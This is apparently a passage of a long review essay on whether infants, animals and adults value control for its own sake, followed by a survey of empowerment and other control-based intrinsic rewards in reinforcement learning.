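All these experiments used things that babies like. Megan Gunnar-vonGnechten used a toy that might frighten them, a mechanical monkey that noisily clapped its cymbals. In *Changing a frightening toy into a pleasant one by allowing the infant to control it* (1978), she let some one-year-olds set the monkey off by pressing a panel. For yoked infants, it went off on the same schedule regardless of what they did. The infants with control showed less fear and more pleasure, though the difference was clearer in boys than in girls.

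The monkey was unpleasant for infants who could not control it, so a liking for its movement doesn't explain why the others enjoyed it. Frustration doesn't explain this either, because Gunnar-vonGnechten took nothing away from any of the infants. But a child who presses a panel knows when the cymbals are about to crash, while the yoked child gets no warning. The child with the panel can also wait until it feels ready, or stop pressing altogether. These infants may have liked the panel because it made the monkey less frightening, in which case control was valuable to them as a means.

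### Watching one's own legs

Babies might be expected to most enjoy controlling the things they control most completely. A live video of a baby's own legs matches every movement exactly, unlike a mobile, while a recording of another baby's legs doesn't respond to the baby at all. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) showed five-month-olds both videos side by side for four minutes and timed how long they looked at each.

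Earlier studies of this kind had shown babies their own faces, so the live picture also differed from a recording in eye contact. Bahrick and Watson filmed babies only from the waist down and put them all in yellow booties. They also recorded each baby's live picture and showed it to the next baby as the picture of another baby's legs. Across the group, the live and recorded pictures therefore contained about the same amount of kicking.

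| Experiment with 20 five-month-olds | Share of looking time spent on the picture they did not control | Infants who looked at it more |
|---|---|---|
| Own legs live, another baby's recorded | 65% | 16 |
| The same, with a bib hiding the baby's legs from its own view | 66% | 17 |
| Own legs live, own legs recorded earlier, with the bib | 69% | 18 |

In all three experiments the infants preferred to look at the picture they had no influence over, so they could evidently tell the two apart. They could do this even when the bib hid their legs, so they must have matched the screen to the feeling of moving them. In the third experiment they could not have relied on recognising their own legs, because both pictures showed them. These infants had already watched their live legs for four minutes during the recording and could have grown tired of them, but the infants in the other two experiments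 had not, and their results were almost the same.

Looking at something doesn't necessarily mean liking it, but these results are still hard to reconcile with a simple claim that infants want as much control as possible. Bahrick and Watson suggest that the live picture bored the infants because it added nothing to what they could already feel from their muscles and joints. They also suggest that infants take something perfectly contingent on their movements to be part of their own body, and something imperfectly contingent to be separate from it. For example, a mobile swings in its own rhythm after a baby hits it, and a mother may answer a smile with a word. Watson thought that babies turn from perfect to imperfect contingency at around three months, as they become more interested in other people.

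A fourth experiment, with 29 three-month-olds, gives this idea some support. On average they spent 47 percent of their looking time on the other baby's legs, about what chance would produce. But only three divided their time roughly evenly. Fourteen looked mostly at their own legs and twelve mostly at the other baby's, as one might expect if some had made the change and others hadn't. Bahrick and Watson acknowledge that each baby may instead have looked mostly to whichever side it favoured.

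### Offering a choice

In 1970 Devendra Singh let children of about six choose between two chairs. In one they could press a lever ten times for each marble, and in the other they got marbles at the same rate without pressing. They got more of their marbles by pressing. The equal rates rule out a preference for more marbles, but the children may have pressed because sitting still was dull or because they thought the adult wanted them to, rather than because they wanted control.

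In 1987 Cushing, who knew of no such test with infants, ran one with 21 children aged one to four. Each child sat in front of two panels, and touching either one started 15 seconds of slides of cartoon characters and animals. With one panel, each further touch brought up the next slide, while with the other, the slides changed by themselves at the pace the child had set on its last turn with control. After some practice with both, the children chose between the panels repeatedly, and Cushing swapped the two partway through.

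The children showed no preference. In each block of five choices, they picked the panel with control 2.54 times on average and the other 2.35 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also pressed the two panels almost equally often while the slides were showing (4.03 times per turn with control and 3.81 without), so many of them may not have noticed that only one panel responded to these presses. The automatic panel also responded to the first touch, so the children were choosing between more control and less. Cushing's result is therefore weak evidence that children don't care about control, but it is a reason not to infer a preference for control from smiles.

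By 1990, psychologists could be confident that babies in their first months learn which of their movements have effects. Repeating whatever had worked would produce the kicking, the head turns and even the change of legs, so the results did not require planning. Hull's explanation seemed to fit newborns poorly, because they had so little experience of control leading to food. White's effectance motive fitted the smiles and the anger better. But a baby who moves a mobile has an effect, can predict the movement and gets a response like one from a partner, and no experiment had yet separated all three.

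## Whether animals and adults value control in itself, 1967–2026

In the mid-1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, gave dogs 64 electric shocks that the dogs could not control, each paired with a tone. When they later put the dogs in a box where jumping over a barrier would end the shock, most of them never learned to jump. Two other students in the laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and that this, rather than the shocks themselves, kept them from learning to jump.

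In 1967, Maier and Seligman tested this with three groups of eight dogs, as they describe in *Learned Helplessness* (1976). Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Yoked dogs got the same number, length and pattern of shocks, but pressing their panels did nothing. The third group got no shocks. A day later, all 24 dogs went into the box with the barrier. The escape group jumped as readily as the dogs that had not been shocked the day before, while six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

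Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing two probabilities. If a shock ends half the time when a dog presses a panel and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, the dog has some control. If the two probabilities are equal for everything the dog can do, it has none. They argued that the yoked dogs had learned that the probabilities were equal, expected this to continue and so stopped trying. They called this learned helplessness. The dogs were physically able to jump. When the experimenters opened a door on the far side at the end of a session, a dog that had sat through every shock often bounded across to get out.

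Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, two thirds became helpless and the rest escaped normally. About 5 percent of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn to escape.

### Maier and Seligman change their minds

The theory had trouble explaining why helplessness wore off in two or three days, since a dog that had learned a general fact about its situation should have remembered it for longer. In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded that they "got it backward", because passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, and an animal can instead learn that it has control.

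Most of the evidence comes from male rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain that shocks excite serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and that the serotonin inhibits escape and increases fear. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex quiets these cells. When researchers temporarily inactivated this region in rats that could stop the shocks, the rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but later they were as passive as rats that had had no control. Stimulating the region protected rats that could not stop the shocks.

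The protective effect of control also depended on how a rat had learned to turn the wheel. Rats kept turning it when researchers blocked a brain region needed for either goal-directed learning or habits, but only blocking the goal-directed region removed the protection. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males but got no protection from it, apparently because they relied on the habit system. Turning the wheel did protect them after researchers used a drug to shift them toward the goal-directed system.

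Some psychologists think the reversal goes too far. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to deny that helplessness can be learned.

Either way, these experiments provide little evidence about whether rats value control, because no rat could choose between a working wheel and a useless one. They do show that a rat's brain can register control separately from relief, since the yoked rats got relief at exactly the same moments. Control also did not make the experience milder in every respect. According to Baratta and colleagues, stress hormones rose as much in rats with control as in rats without it, and both groups lost some of their taste for sugar water.

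One later result looks more like a change in motivation. A week after controlling shocks, rats competed harder for a warm spot on a cold floor than rats that had never been shocked. Learned value could explain this, because the first group's earlier efforts had worked.

### Monkeys that worked for their treats

Pain is a poor test of whether animals like control for its own sake, since any animal would want to stop the pain. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, used food, water and treats instead. They raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. Monkeys in two of the groups, the masters, could get food, water and treats by operating devices in their cages. Yoked monkeys had the same devices, but theirs did nothing. They got food or a treat whenever a master earned one.

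Mineka and colleagues report that the masters were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot and explored more. The monkeys in a group lived together and could affect one another, so there were fewer independent comparisons than 20 animals would suggest. Masters could also predict when a treat was coming. *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) reports a later study of 12 infants, in which masters had a lever for treats over 12 weeks. The masters' resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ from those of yoked infants.

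If growing up with control made the monkeys bolder, it was probably good for them. That would be evidence that they needed control in Deci and Ryan's sense, the way a plant needs water. It doesn't show that they wanted control, because nobody let them choose between the two kinds of cage.

### Pigeons choosing to choose

Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, let pigeons choose between two white keys. Pecking one sometimes led to a free-choice period, and pecking the other sometimes led to a forced-choice period. In each period four more keys lit up, three green and one red with free choice, or one green and three red with forced choice. Pecking a green key brought food after a fixed interval, and pecking a red one never did. Both periods therefore had the same food schedule, number of lights and number of colours. The pigeons consistently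 preferred the white key that led to free choice.

The preference is usually small. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-Choice Preference When One Alternative Is Rarely or Never Chosen*, compare it to the preference birds might show between a key that gives 52.5 rewards an hour and one that gives 47.5. They also tested whether birds would value an option they didn't use. A green key gave a reward after 20 seconds and a yellow key after 40, so the birds almost never pecked yellow. They still tended to prefer a choice of green and yellow to a choice of green and a red key that never gave a reward. The data were fragile, however, because two of the five birds became too erratic to finish the experiment and the researchers left two others out of the main results.

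*Choosing to Choose* (Goldsmith, 2013) found a preference for free choice in hens. *Pigeons' preference for free choice* (Cerutti and Catania, 1997) tested whether pigeons simply like having a larger area to peck, and found that the number of keys mattered more than their area.

Other results are less favourable. In *Escape from freedom* (Hayes and colleagues, 1981), pigeons almost always took a path with no choice over one with a choice that included some immediate food. Pigeons that have recently had only free choice also shift toward forced choice when they can get both. The newest test, *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026), used 11 pigeons and rewarded them after half of all choices. Three preferred to choose, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred not to choose. Two of the three that preferred to choose also strongly favoured one key location, so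 they may have wanted access to that location rather than a choice.

Even a robust preference for free choice would not quite be a preference for control. In Catania and Sagvolden's forced-choice period, a bird got food if it pecked green and none if it pecked red, so its choice of key already strongly influenced whether it got food. Adding green keys gave it more ways to get the same food, but no more influence over whether it got any.

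### What people give up in order to choose

In 2011 Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado scanned people's brains while a cue showed whether they would get to choose on the next trial. The ventral striatum, which is often active when people expect a reward, responded more when the cue signaled a choice. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* replicated this response in a larger sample and found that it was weaker in people with more symptoms of depression.

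*Reward Sensitivity Enhances Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Activation during Free Choice* found no such difference in the striatum and raised the possibility that people value choosing because they expect it to get them the best option. A brain response to the prospect of choosing can't rule this out, because the striatum also responds to cues for money, which people value for what it can buy.

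Economists have tried to measure the value of choosing as a price. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people play a game in which they could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to another player, and each option amounted to a lottery. The researchers found the point at which a player was just willing to hand over the decision, then measured how much the same two lotteries were worth to that player outside the game. Suppose the lottery from handing over the decision is worth 110 to a player and the one from keeping it is worth 100. If she is indifferent between them in the game, having the decision must be worth another 10 to her.

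A large majority of the players valued decision rights beyond the money they could expect from them. However, players who gave up the right had to let somebody else decide, and they might have disliked being subject to another person's will without caring much about influence. Later experiments with teams also suggest that this extra value reflects more than a desire for influence. Teams that reached decisions smoothly placed much less extra value on the right than individuals did, often none that could be detected, while teams that disagreed among themselves valued it very highly.

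*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) found that subjects preferred to choose for themselves rather than carry out an action a computer had selected, even when both brought the same certain reward. They also gave up some reward for the chance to choose. The preference varied between people. In the models that best fitted their behaviour, 28 percent of subjects were sensitive to the worst outcome a free choice could bring.

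### Slot machines that differ and slot machines that match

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, came closest to varying control itself. They had 24 students play imaginary slot machines that paid out blue, green and red tokens. Two machines gave green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3. The other two had the same probabilities but gave blue instead of green. Before each block of six plays, a student picked one of two rooms, each containing two machines. Some rooms had two machines of the same kind, so it made no difference which one the student played, and others had one of each.

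The measure of control in a room was how far its machines' outcomes diverged, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

divergence = uncertainty about the colour when the machine is picked at random − average uncertainty when the machine is known

Each machine alone leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the colour. In a room with differing machines, the uncertainty before knowing which machine will run is 1.58 bits, so the divergence is 1.58 − 0.88 = 0.70 bits. With matching machines, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits either way, so the divergence is 0.

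When every machine had the same expected pay, students clearly preferred rooms whose machines differed, an effect of about one standard deviation. All the money was imaginary, and they earned almost the same amount in both kinds of room, $10.84 and $10.72 a block. In other blocks, the room with matching machines offered more, $2.30 a play against $1.95, but the students showed no reliable preference for it. Mistry and Liljeholm took this as a sign that students gave up money for control.

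A simpler explanation is that a student could enter the $1.95 room, always play the better machine, and lose nothing compared with the matching room. The $1.95 is the average of the room's two machines, one worth $2.30 and one worth $1.60.

Control could also raise a student's earnings in the blocks with equal pay, because the experimenters changed the token values every few blocks, always after the student had committed to a room. A student whose machines differed could then switch to the better one, while a student whose machines matched could not earn more by switching.

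This matters for the second experiment, in which another 24 students could play for themselves or let a computer alternate between the machines. The experiment was meant to rule out a simple liking for varied colours, since the computer would provide that variety just as well. The table gives the expected pay after the values change, assuming the change is equally likely to favour green or blue.

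| Machines in the room | Who plays | Expected pay per play after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Student, using the better machine | $2.30 |
| Different | Computer | $1.95 |
| Matching | Student | $1.95 |
| Matching | Computer | $1.95 |

Students preferred differing machines to matching ones when they could play the machines themselves. When they had to choose between playing matching machines themselves and having the computer play differing ones, they chose at chance. They also preferred playing to letting the computer play, more strongly when both rooms had differing machines than when both had matching ones. A student who cared only about the imaginary money and kept the changes in mind would have had the same preferences.

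The changes were infrequent and average earnings barely differed between rooms, so such a student would have had to anticipate the benefit rather than learn it from results. But the experiment rules out a taste for variety much better than it rules out control as an instrumental subgoal. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might shrink or disappear if token values stayed fixed.

### Habits that subjects bring with them

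A better experiment could keep the token values fixed and make control useless throughout. Students might still prefer the differing machines out of habit, like the learner in the lamp example, because choosing for themselves had usually turned out better over some twenty years of experience. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* allows for both sources of preference, with an inherent value of choice that good outcomes then reinforce. Catania and Sagvolden also left open whether their pigeons' preference was learned or evolved.

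Catania, de Souza and Ono doubt that the birds learned the preference, because it does not reliably grow with the number of alternatives. That argument is weak, since a bird could have learned that two options are better than one without learning anything about three or four. The preference's persistence across repeated sessions is stronger evidence against learning. If both white keys keep leading to the same food, a model-free learner's estimates for them should converge, and any preference it brought from elsewhere should fade. Three of the birds moved back toward free choice when the experimenters offered it again, which is suggestive, but the sample is small.

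A preference for choosing can also last without any intrinsic reward for control if the agent learns differently from the outcomes of its own choices than from those of imposed ones. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 or 0 equally often. When the computer chooses, the player learns at the same rate from wins and losses, so the player's estimate of the average reward settles around 0.5. When the player chooses, the learning rate is 0.3 after a win and 0.1 after a loss, so the estimate settles around 0.75, where the upward correction after a win (0.3 × 0.25) equals the downward correction after a loss (0.1 × 0.75). The player will therefore prefer choosing indefinitely, although it earns no more reward.

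If every play gives a reward of 1, both of this player's estimates settle at 1, and its preference for choosing should disappear. The subjects of Munuera and colleagues still preferred to choose when rewards were guaranteed, so unequal learning rates can't be the whole explanation for their preference. Munuera and colleagues modeled the subjects as overvaluing rewards they had obtained by choosing. If people add a bonus each time their choice is rewarded, that bonus is hard to distinguish from an intrinsic reward for choosing, at least when the choice succeeds.

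Experimenters could test this more directly by raising some animals with levers that bring food, some with yoked food, and some in cages where working a lever always brings slightly less food than waiting. Each animal would then choose between a lever that turns on a light and an identical light that comes on by itself after a warning. If animals only learn to value control, the first group should prefer the lever at first and the third group should avoid it. If they value control in itself, even the yoked animals should come to prefer the lever once they discover that it works. Mineka and her colleagues raised monkeys in the first two ways but measured their fear and exploration instead of offering them this choice.

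Such an experiment would still be hard to interpret. No animal grows up entirely without control, since even a yoked infant monkey can cling, turn its head and suck. A yoked animal that ignores the lever may also have failed to notice that it works, like some of Watson and Ramey's infants with their mobile, so the experimenters would have to check for this. Human newborns have had the least time to learn that control is useful, but DeCasper and Carstens did not let them choose between controlling the singing and hearing it just as predictably without control.

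## Empowerment and other control objectives in reinforcement learning, 2005–2026

Every animal in an experiment has a history of being fed, but a programmer can build an agent with no history and specify its entire reward. If that reward depends only on the agent's influence over its environment, the agent cannot be seeking influence to get food. Researchers have proposed such rewards since 2005. Earlier work on intrinsic rewards mostly used curiosity, and how curiosity fails helps explain what a measure of influence has to capture.

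### Curiosity and the noisy television

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that trains a model to predict its next observation and is rewarded by the size of the model's error. Once the model has learned to predict one part of the world, the agent gets no more reward from that part and moves on.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents only this kind of reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. The agents never saw the score but often raised it, and one found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. They also tended to stay alive. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

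Randomness is a problem for agents rewarded for prediction error, because even a perfect model cannot predict a coin toss, so the error never goes away. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave their agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents also got a reward for reaching the farthest room. They took far longer to learn the way with the television there, though some eventually did.

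Some fixes for this don't involve influence. Schmidhuber himself soon suggested rewarding the drop in error after each learning step, a drop that is small on average for noise. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and reward only the error above that estimate. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, their agent learned a more accurate model than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rarely seen places.

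Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. In 2012 Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling applied "contingency awareness", a term John Watson had used in studying infants, to Atari games. Their program learned which regions of the screen, such as the agent's own paddle or ship, depended on the agent's next action, and used those regions to help estimate values. This generally improved play on 46 games not used to develop the method. The reward was still the game's score, so the agent could tell what it controlled without being rewarded for controlling it. The same might be true of a baby that notices which mobile responds to its kicks.

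Some of Burda and colleagues' agents used a similar filter, a network that learned to predict the agent's action from its observations before and after. The television slowed them down too. Such a filter can remove a television that flickers by itself, but not one whose remote control the agent is holding, because the agent does cause the channel to change. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes noise already in the environment from noise that the agent triggers. A good measure of influence therefore has to depend on how well the agent can choose the outcome, not only on whether its action changes something.

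Empowerment, the best-known measure of this kind, meets that requirement, although Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), were looking for a single utility function that would suit any animal or robot. They noted that a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, that a rich person can do more things, and that good Othello players try to keep many moves open. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013), a review of the first eight years of work, calls it a complement to curiosity. An agent with high empowerment in its current position can be satisfied there, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

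### Influence in bits

Empowerment treats acting as sending a message. The agent "writes" with its actions and "reads" the result with its sensors some steps later, and its empowerment is the most information it could get across. For an agent in situation *s*:

empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of [ H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*) ]

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions that starts in *s*, *S*′ is the state the agent observes after them, and H is uncertainty in bits. H(*S*′) is the uncertainty about *S*′ for someone who doesn't know which actions the agent will take, and it is large when the agent can bring about many different results. H(*S*′ | *A*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the actions, and it is large when the same actions can lead to different results. The difference between them is the mutual information between *A* and *S*′. The agent picks each sequence with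 probability *p*(*a*), and "max" means the formula uses the probabilities that make the difference largest.

Mistry and Liljeholm measured control over slot machines as the same difference, with the probabilities fixed at one half for each machine. In their rooms, no other probabilities would have given more than 0.70 bits.

On a deterministic grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, H(*S*′ | *A*) is 0, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in *n* steps. On an open floor, this number is 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1.

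| Position | Steps | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 5 | log2 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | log2 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Open floor | 2 | 13 | log2 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | log2 6 = 2.58 bits |

An agent in the corner has five actions, but two of them run into walls and have the same result as staying put. This is also why the formula needs a maximum. If the agent picked all five actions equally often, it would stay in the corner three times out of five, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. It reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by choosing actions so that it ends up in each of the three cells equally often.

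Unreliable actions count for less. A switch that turns a lamp on or off carries 1 bit if it always works. If it does the opposite 10 percent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain after the agent acts, so the switch carries 0.53 bits. A screen of pure noise carries none, because knowing the agent's action doesn't help predict the picture.

Suppose an agent has a remote control that jumps to one of 100 other channels at random. The agent can choose only whether the channel changes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. A curious agent whose reward is its surprise in bits gets log2 100 = 6.64 bits from every press, even after its model is as good as it can be.

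*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* describes a similar effect in simulated agents, which lost empowerment when they interacted with others whose behaviour they could not predict. Maximising empowerment was enough to make them avoid collisions. An agent rewarded for surprise would instead be drawn to unpredictability.

### Sensors, actions and horizon

To calculate an agent's empowerment, researchers must first choose what it senses, what it can do and how far ahead to look. Each choice can change which states have the highest empowerment.

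Klyubin and colleagues showed how much empowerment depends on an agent's sensors by adding a box to their grid. Over five steps, an agent on the open floor has log2 61 = 5.93 bits of empowerment. If it can both push and see the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it can control the box's position as well as its own. If it can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell. An immovable box slightly lowers empowerment in the cells around it by blocking some paths.

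Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *Empowerment*, defines empowerment by the effects an agent can produce and perceive, whether or not they are useful. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, this doesn't count toward the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices the firing. An animal that can produce a flash in the dark and see it gains empowerment even if the flash is useless.

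The set of actions matters just as much. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) let an agent in a grid world pick up a key that opened closed-off areas. The agent fetched the key and then settled in the middle of the room, from which it could now reach the most places. In another grid, with a wall and a narrow doorway, the best position depended on the horizon. With a short horizon, the doorway and the middle of each room all scored well, but with a longer one the doorway was best because the agent could quickly get deep into either room from there.

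Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment will then avoid a predator it sees coming within its horizon, without needing fear or a separate reward for survival.

### Having control and using it

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Ji, Levine and colleagues contrast a hiker standing on a summit with many trails open to her with a hiker walking down one of them. They call the first "potential empowerment" and use "effective empowerment" for the information that a particular way of behaving actually sends into the future. Belikov points out that potential empowerment depends on the situation, the workings of the environment and the available actions, not on how the agent behaves, so an agent can raise it only by getting into a better situation.

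This makes empowerment an odd match for the motives psychologists had described. The effect-seeker with its lamp is rewarded each time a press has an effect. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment would stay near a working switch but have no reason to press it, much as a miser keeps money without spending it. Robert White's children knocked down their towers, and the babies with mobiles kept kicking, so both groups used their control as well as having it.

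### Guessing the action from the result

The exact calculation is hopeless outside small worlds. The standard algorithm has to go through every sequence of actions and every possible state, and even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible states. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by turning the problem backward. Mutual information is symmetric, so the amount that actions tell about results is also the amount that results tell about actions. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to look at the situations before and after and guess what the agent had done:

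estimate = uncertainty about the action + average log2 of the probability that the decoder gave to the actual action

If the agent chooses on and off equally often with the switch that fails 10 percent of the time, its action has 1 bit of uncertainty. The best possible decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action that the lamp suggests, so the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × log2 0.9 + 0.1 × log2 0.1 = 0.53 bits, the correct value. An overconfident decoder that assigns 0.99 gives 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns 0.5 gives 0. A wrong decoder can only make the estimate too low, which is why such estimates are called variational lower bounds. Training can therefore raise the estimate without exceeding the true value. A second network learns which action sequences to try, to approximate the maximum in the formula.

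Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in rooms small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. Its estimates closely matched the exact values, and both were highest in the centre of a single room and beside the doors when there were two rooms. They then tried larger problems with a horizon of five steps and no external reward. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent built a wall across a corridor and survived behind it. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a physics simulation, an agent learned to escape a predator.

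In most of these tests, the agent looked one action ahead and took the action that led to the highest expected empowerment. An agent that fetched a key to open a door gained only access to more places, though an observer would naturally assume it was trying to get something behind the door.

### Learning skills

Mohamed and Rezende's agent measured its influence by considering sequences of five actions, each fixed in advance and not adjusted to what the agent would observe along the way. This open-loop measure can badly underestimate how much control an agent has when it can observe and react.

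*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) used a grid to show that an open-loop measure, which assumes the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance, can underestimate the agent's control. In half of the cells, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, only left and right were safe. In the other half, only up and down were. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner that was hard to leave, and safe moves sometimes failed. An agent that looked before each step could go anywhere, but one that committed to a sequence would soon lose track of which kind of cell it was in and make a wrong move. The open-loop measure therefore gave the whole area a low value, and a lower one for longer sequences.

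Gregor and colleagues therefore replaced action sequences with options, which are rules for behaving that can respond to what the agent observes and that eventually end. The agent picks an option at random and follows it, and a decoder predicts from the final state which option it was. The agent's reward increases with the probability the decoder assigns to the correct option. With 30 options, the maximum reward is log2 30, or about 4.9 bits, which the agent can reach only if every option ends somewhere recognisably different. In an ordinary grid with random pushes, the agent learned options that led to different places.

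Gregor and colleagues contrast this with rewards for learning a better model of the world. Agents can often control an environment well without understanding much of it, and trying to understand everything might distract them.

In 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published a simpler related method called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). Its decoder predicts the current skill from each state the agent visits, not only the last one. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump. In some standard tasks, one of the learned skills solved the task, although the robots had never received its reward.

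Most skill-discovery methods train an agent to use the control it has from a roughly fixed starting point. They don't train it to go where it would have more control, so they maximise effective rather than potential empowerment.

### An agent that collects tools

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It uses two policies, or learned rules for choosing actions. One policy learns skills, as in the earlier work, and the decoder's average success at telling them apart is used to estimate the empowerment of the place where they began. The other policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to travel to places where the estimate is high. In each practice episode, the travelling policy runs for 100 steps, and then the agent tries a randomly chosen skill from where it ended up.

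They tested SEE in four settings. In a walled arena, a simulated four-legged "ant" went to the centre and stayed there, then used its skills to move off in different directions. In a second version of the arena, where only the position of a ball counted as a result, the ant walked up to the ball and used its skills to kick it in various directions. A robot gripper moved in behind some blocks, where it could knock them around. Two older methods, one of them Mohamed and Rezende's, did much worse in these three settings, and in some of them the agents trained with these methods hardly moved.

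The fourth setting was a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions and 22 achievements such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. SEE's agents reached 7 or 8 achievements per episode with no reward for any of them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic exploration, given the same amount of training. SEE's agents gathered materials, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. In some examples, they killed zombies and, early in training, walled themselves in with plants and crafting tables. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

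This is the most lifelike behaviour that anyone has got from a pure control objective, but the researchers had to adjust the setup to get it. In Crafter, they counted only the agent's inventory as an outcome. If they had included health and hunger, a skill for making the agent hungry would have counted as control. In the three continuous settings, they added random noise to the decoder's input. Otherwise, the decoder could have told skills apart by tiny movements, and an agent could have scored well while barely moving.

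Exploration may also explain some of the agents' success. The skill reward includes a term that is needed to estimate empowerment accurately but discourages exploration, so SEE omits it for the first 30 percent of training and then phases it in. Crafter agents that had the term from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents that never had it unlocked more than nine, the most of any version, but their estimates no longer measured empowerment. This fits Salge and colleagues' view that empowerment complements curiosity rather than replacing it.

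### Control that is no use

Klyubin and colleagues hoped that empowerment would be a good general guide for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need. Ji, Levine and colleagues proved a limited version of this. In a world with finitely many states, where every state is equally likely to be rewarding, a given amount of empowerment guarantees at least some ability to collect whatever reward appears.

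The guarantee is only a minimum, so a place with more empowerment can be worse in practice. In one of their examples, the agent can reliably reach either of two places from one position, and can reach any of three places, less reliably, from another. The first position has more empowerment, but the second is better for an agent that is about to learn where the reward is. They also proved that in continuous worlds, empowerment can be unlimited while its usefulness is almost zero.

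Suppose an agent in a cold room can have either a dial that sets the temperature to any of 1,024 values between 5.00 and 5.01 degrees, or a switch between 5 and 20 degrees. If the agent has a perfect thermometer, the dial gives it log2 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment and the switch gives it 1 bit. An agent that wants control as a means to keeping warm would take the switch, but one that maximises empowerment would take the dial, at least if its horizon is too short for the cold to limit what it can do later.

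Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface with a vast number of irrelevant settings over one that would let the person achieve any goal they might have. In randomly generated environments, empowerment was correlated with a measure of how likely people were to achieve their goals, but roughly half the time the best state by one measure was not the best by the other. Turner and colleagues' POWER, by contrast, measures how well an agent could do under many different rewards.

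### An objective that somebody wrote

These agents show that control-seeking need not serve another goal, because control can be an agent's whole objective. This is true whether the agent looks ahead, as Mohamed and Rezende's did, or learns from reward which actions to repeat, as SEE's do. For the agent in the locked room, getting the key was an instrumental subgoal in the pursuit of control.

In each of these experiments, researchers chose the empowerment formula and decided which variables, actions and horizon it would apply to, so the results do not show that an agent will come to have this objective unless someone writes it in. The same is true of theoretical work. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) studies an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. Practical approximations of that agent need an explicit way to explore, and the paper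 adopts empowerment as an intrinsic reward for this purpose.

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that natural selection has produced organisms that behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have nothing more specific to do. They say "as if" because an animal could behave this way without calculating anything. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for a simulated agent, but they selected the sensors for empowerment, so the experiment could not show that selection for something else would have the same result.

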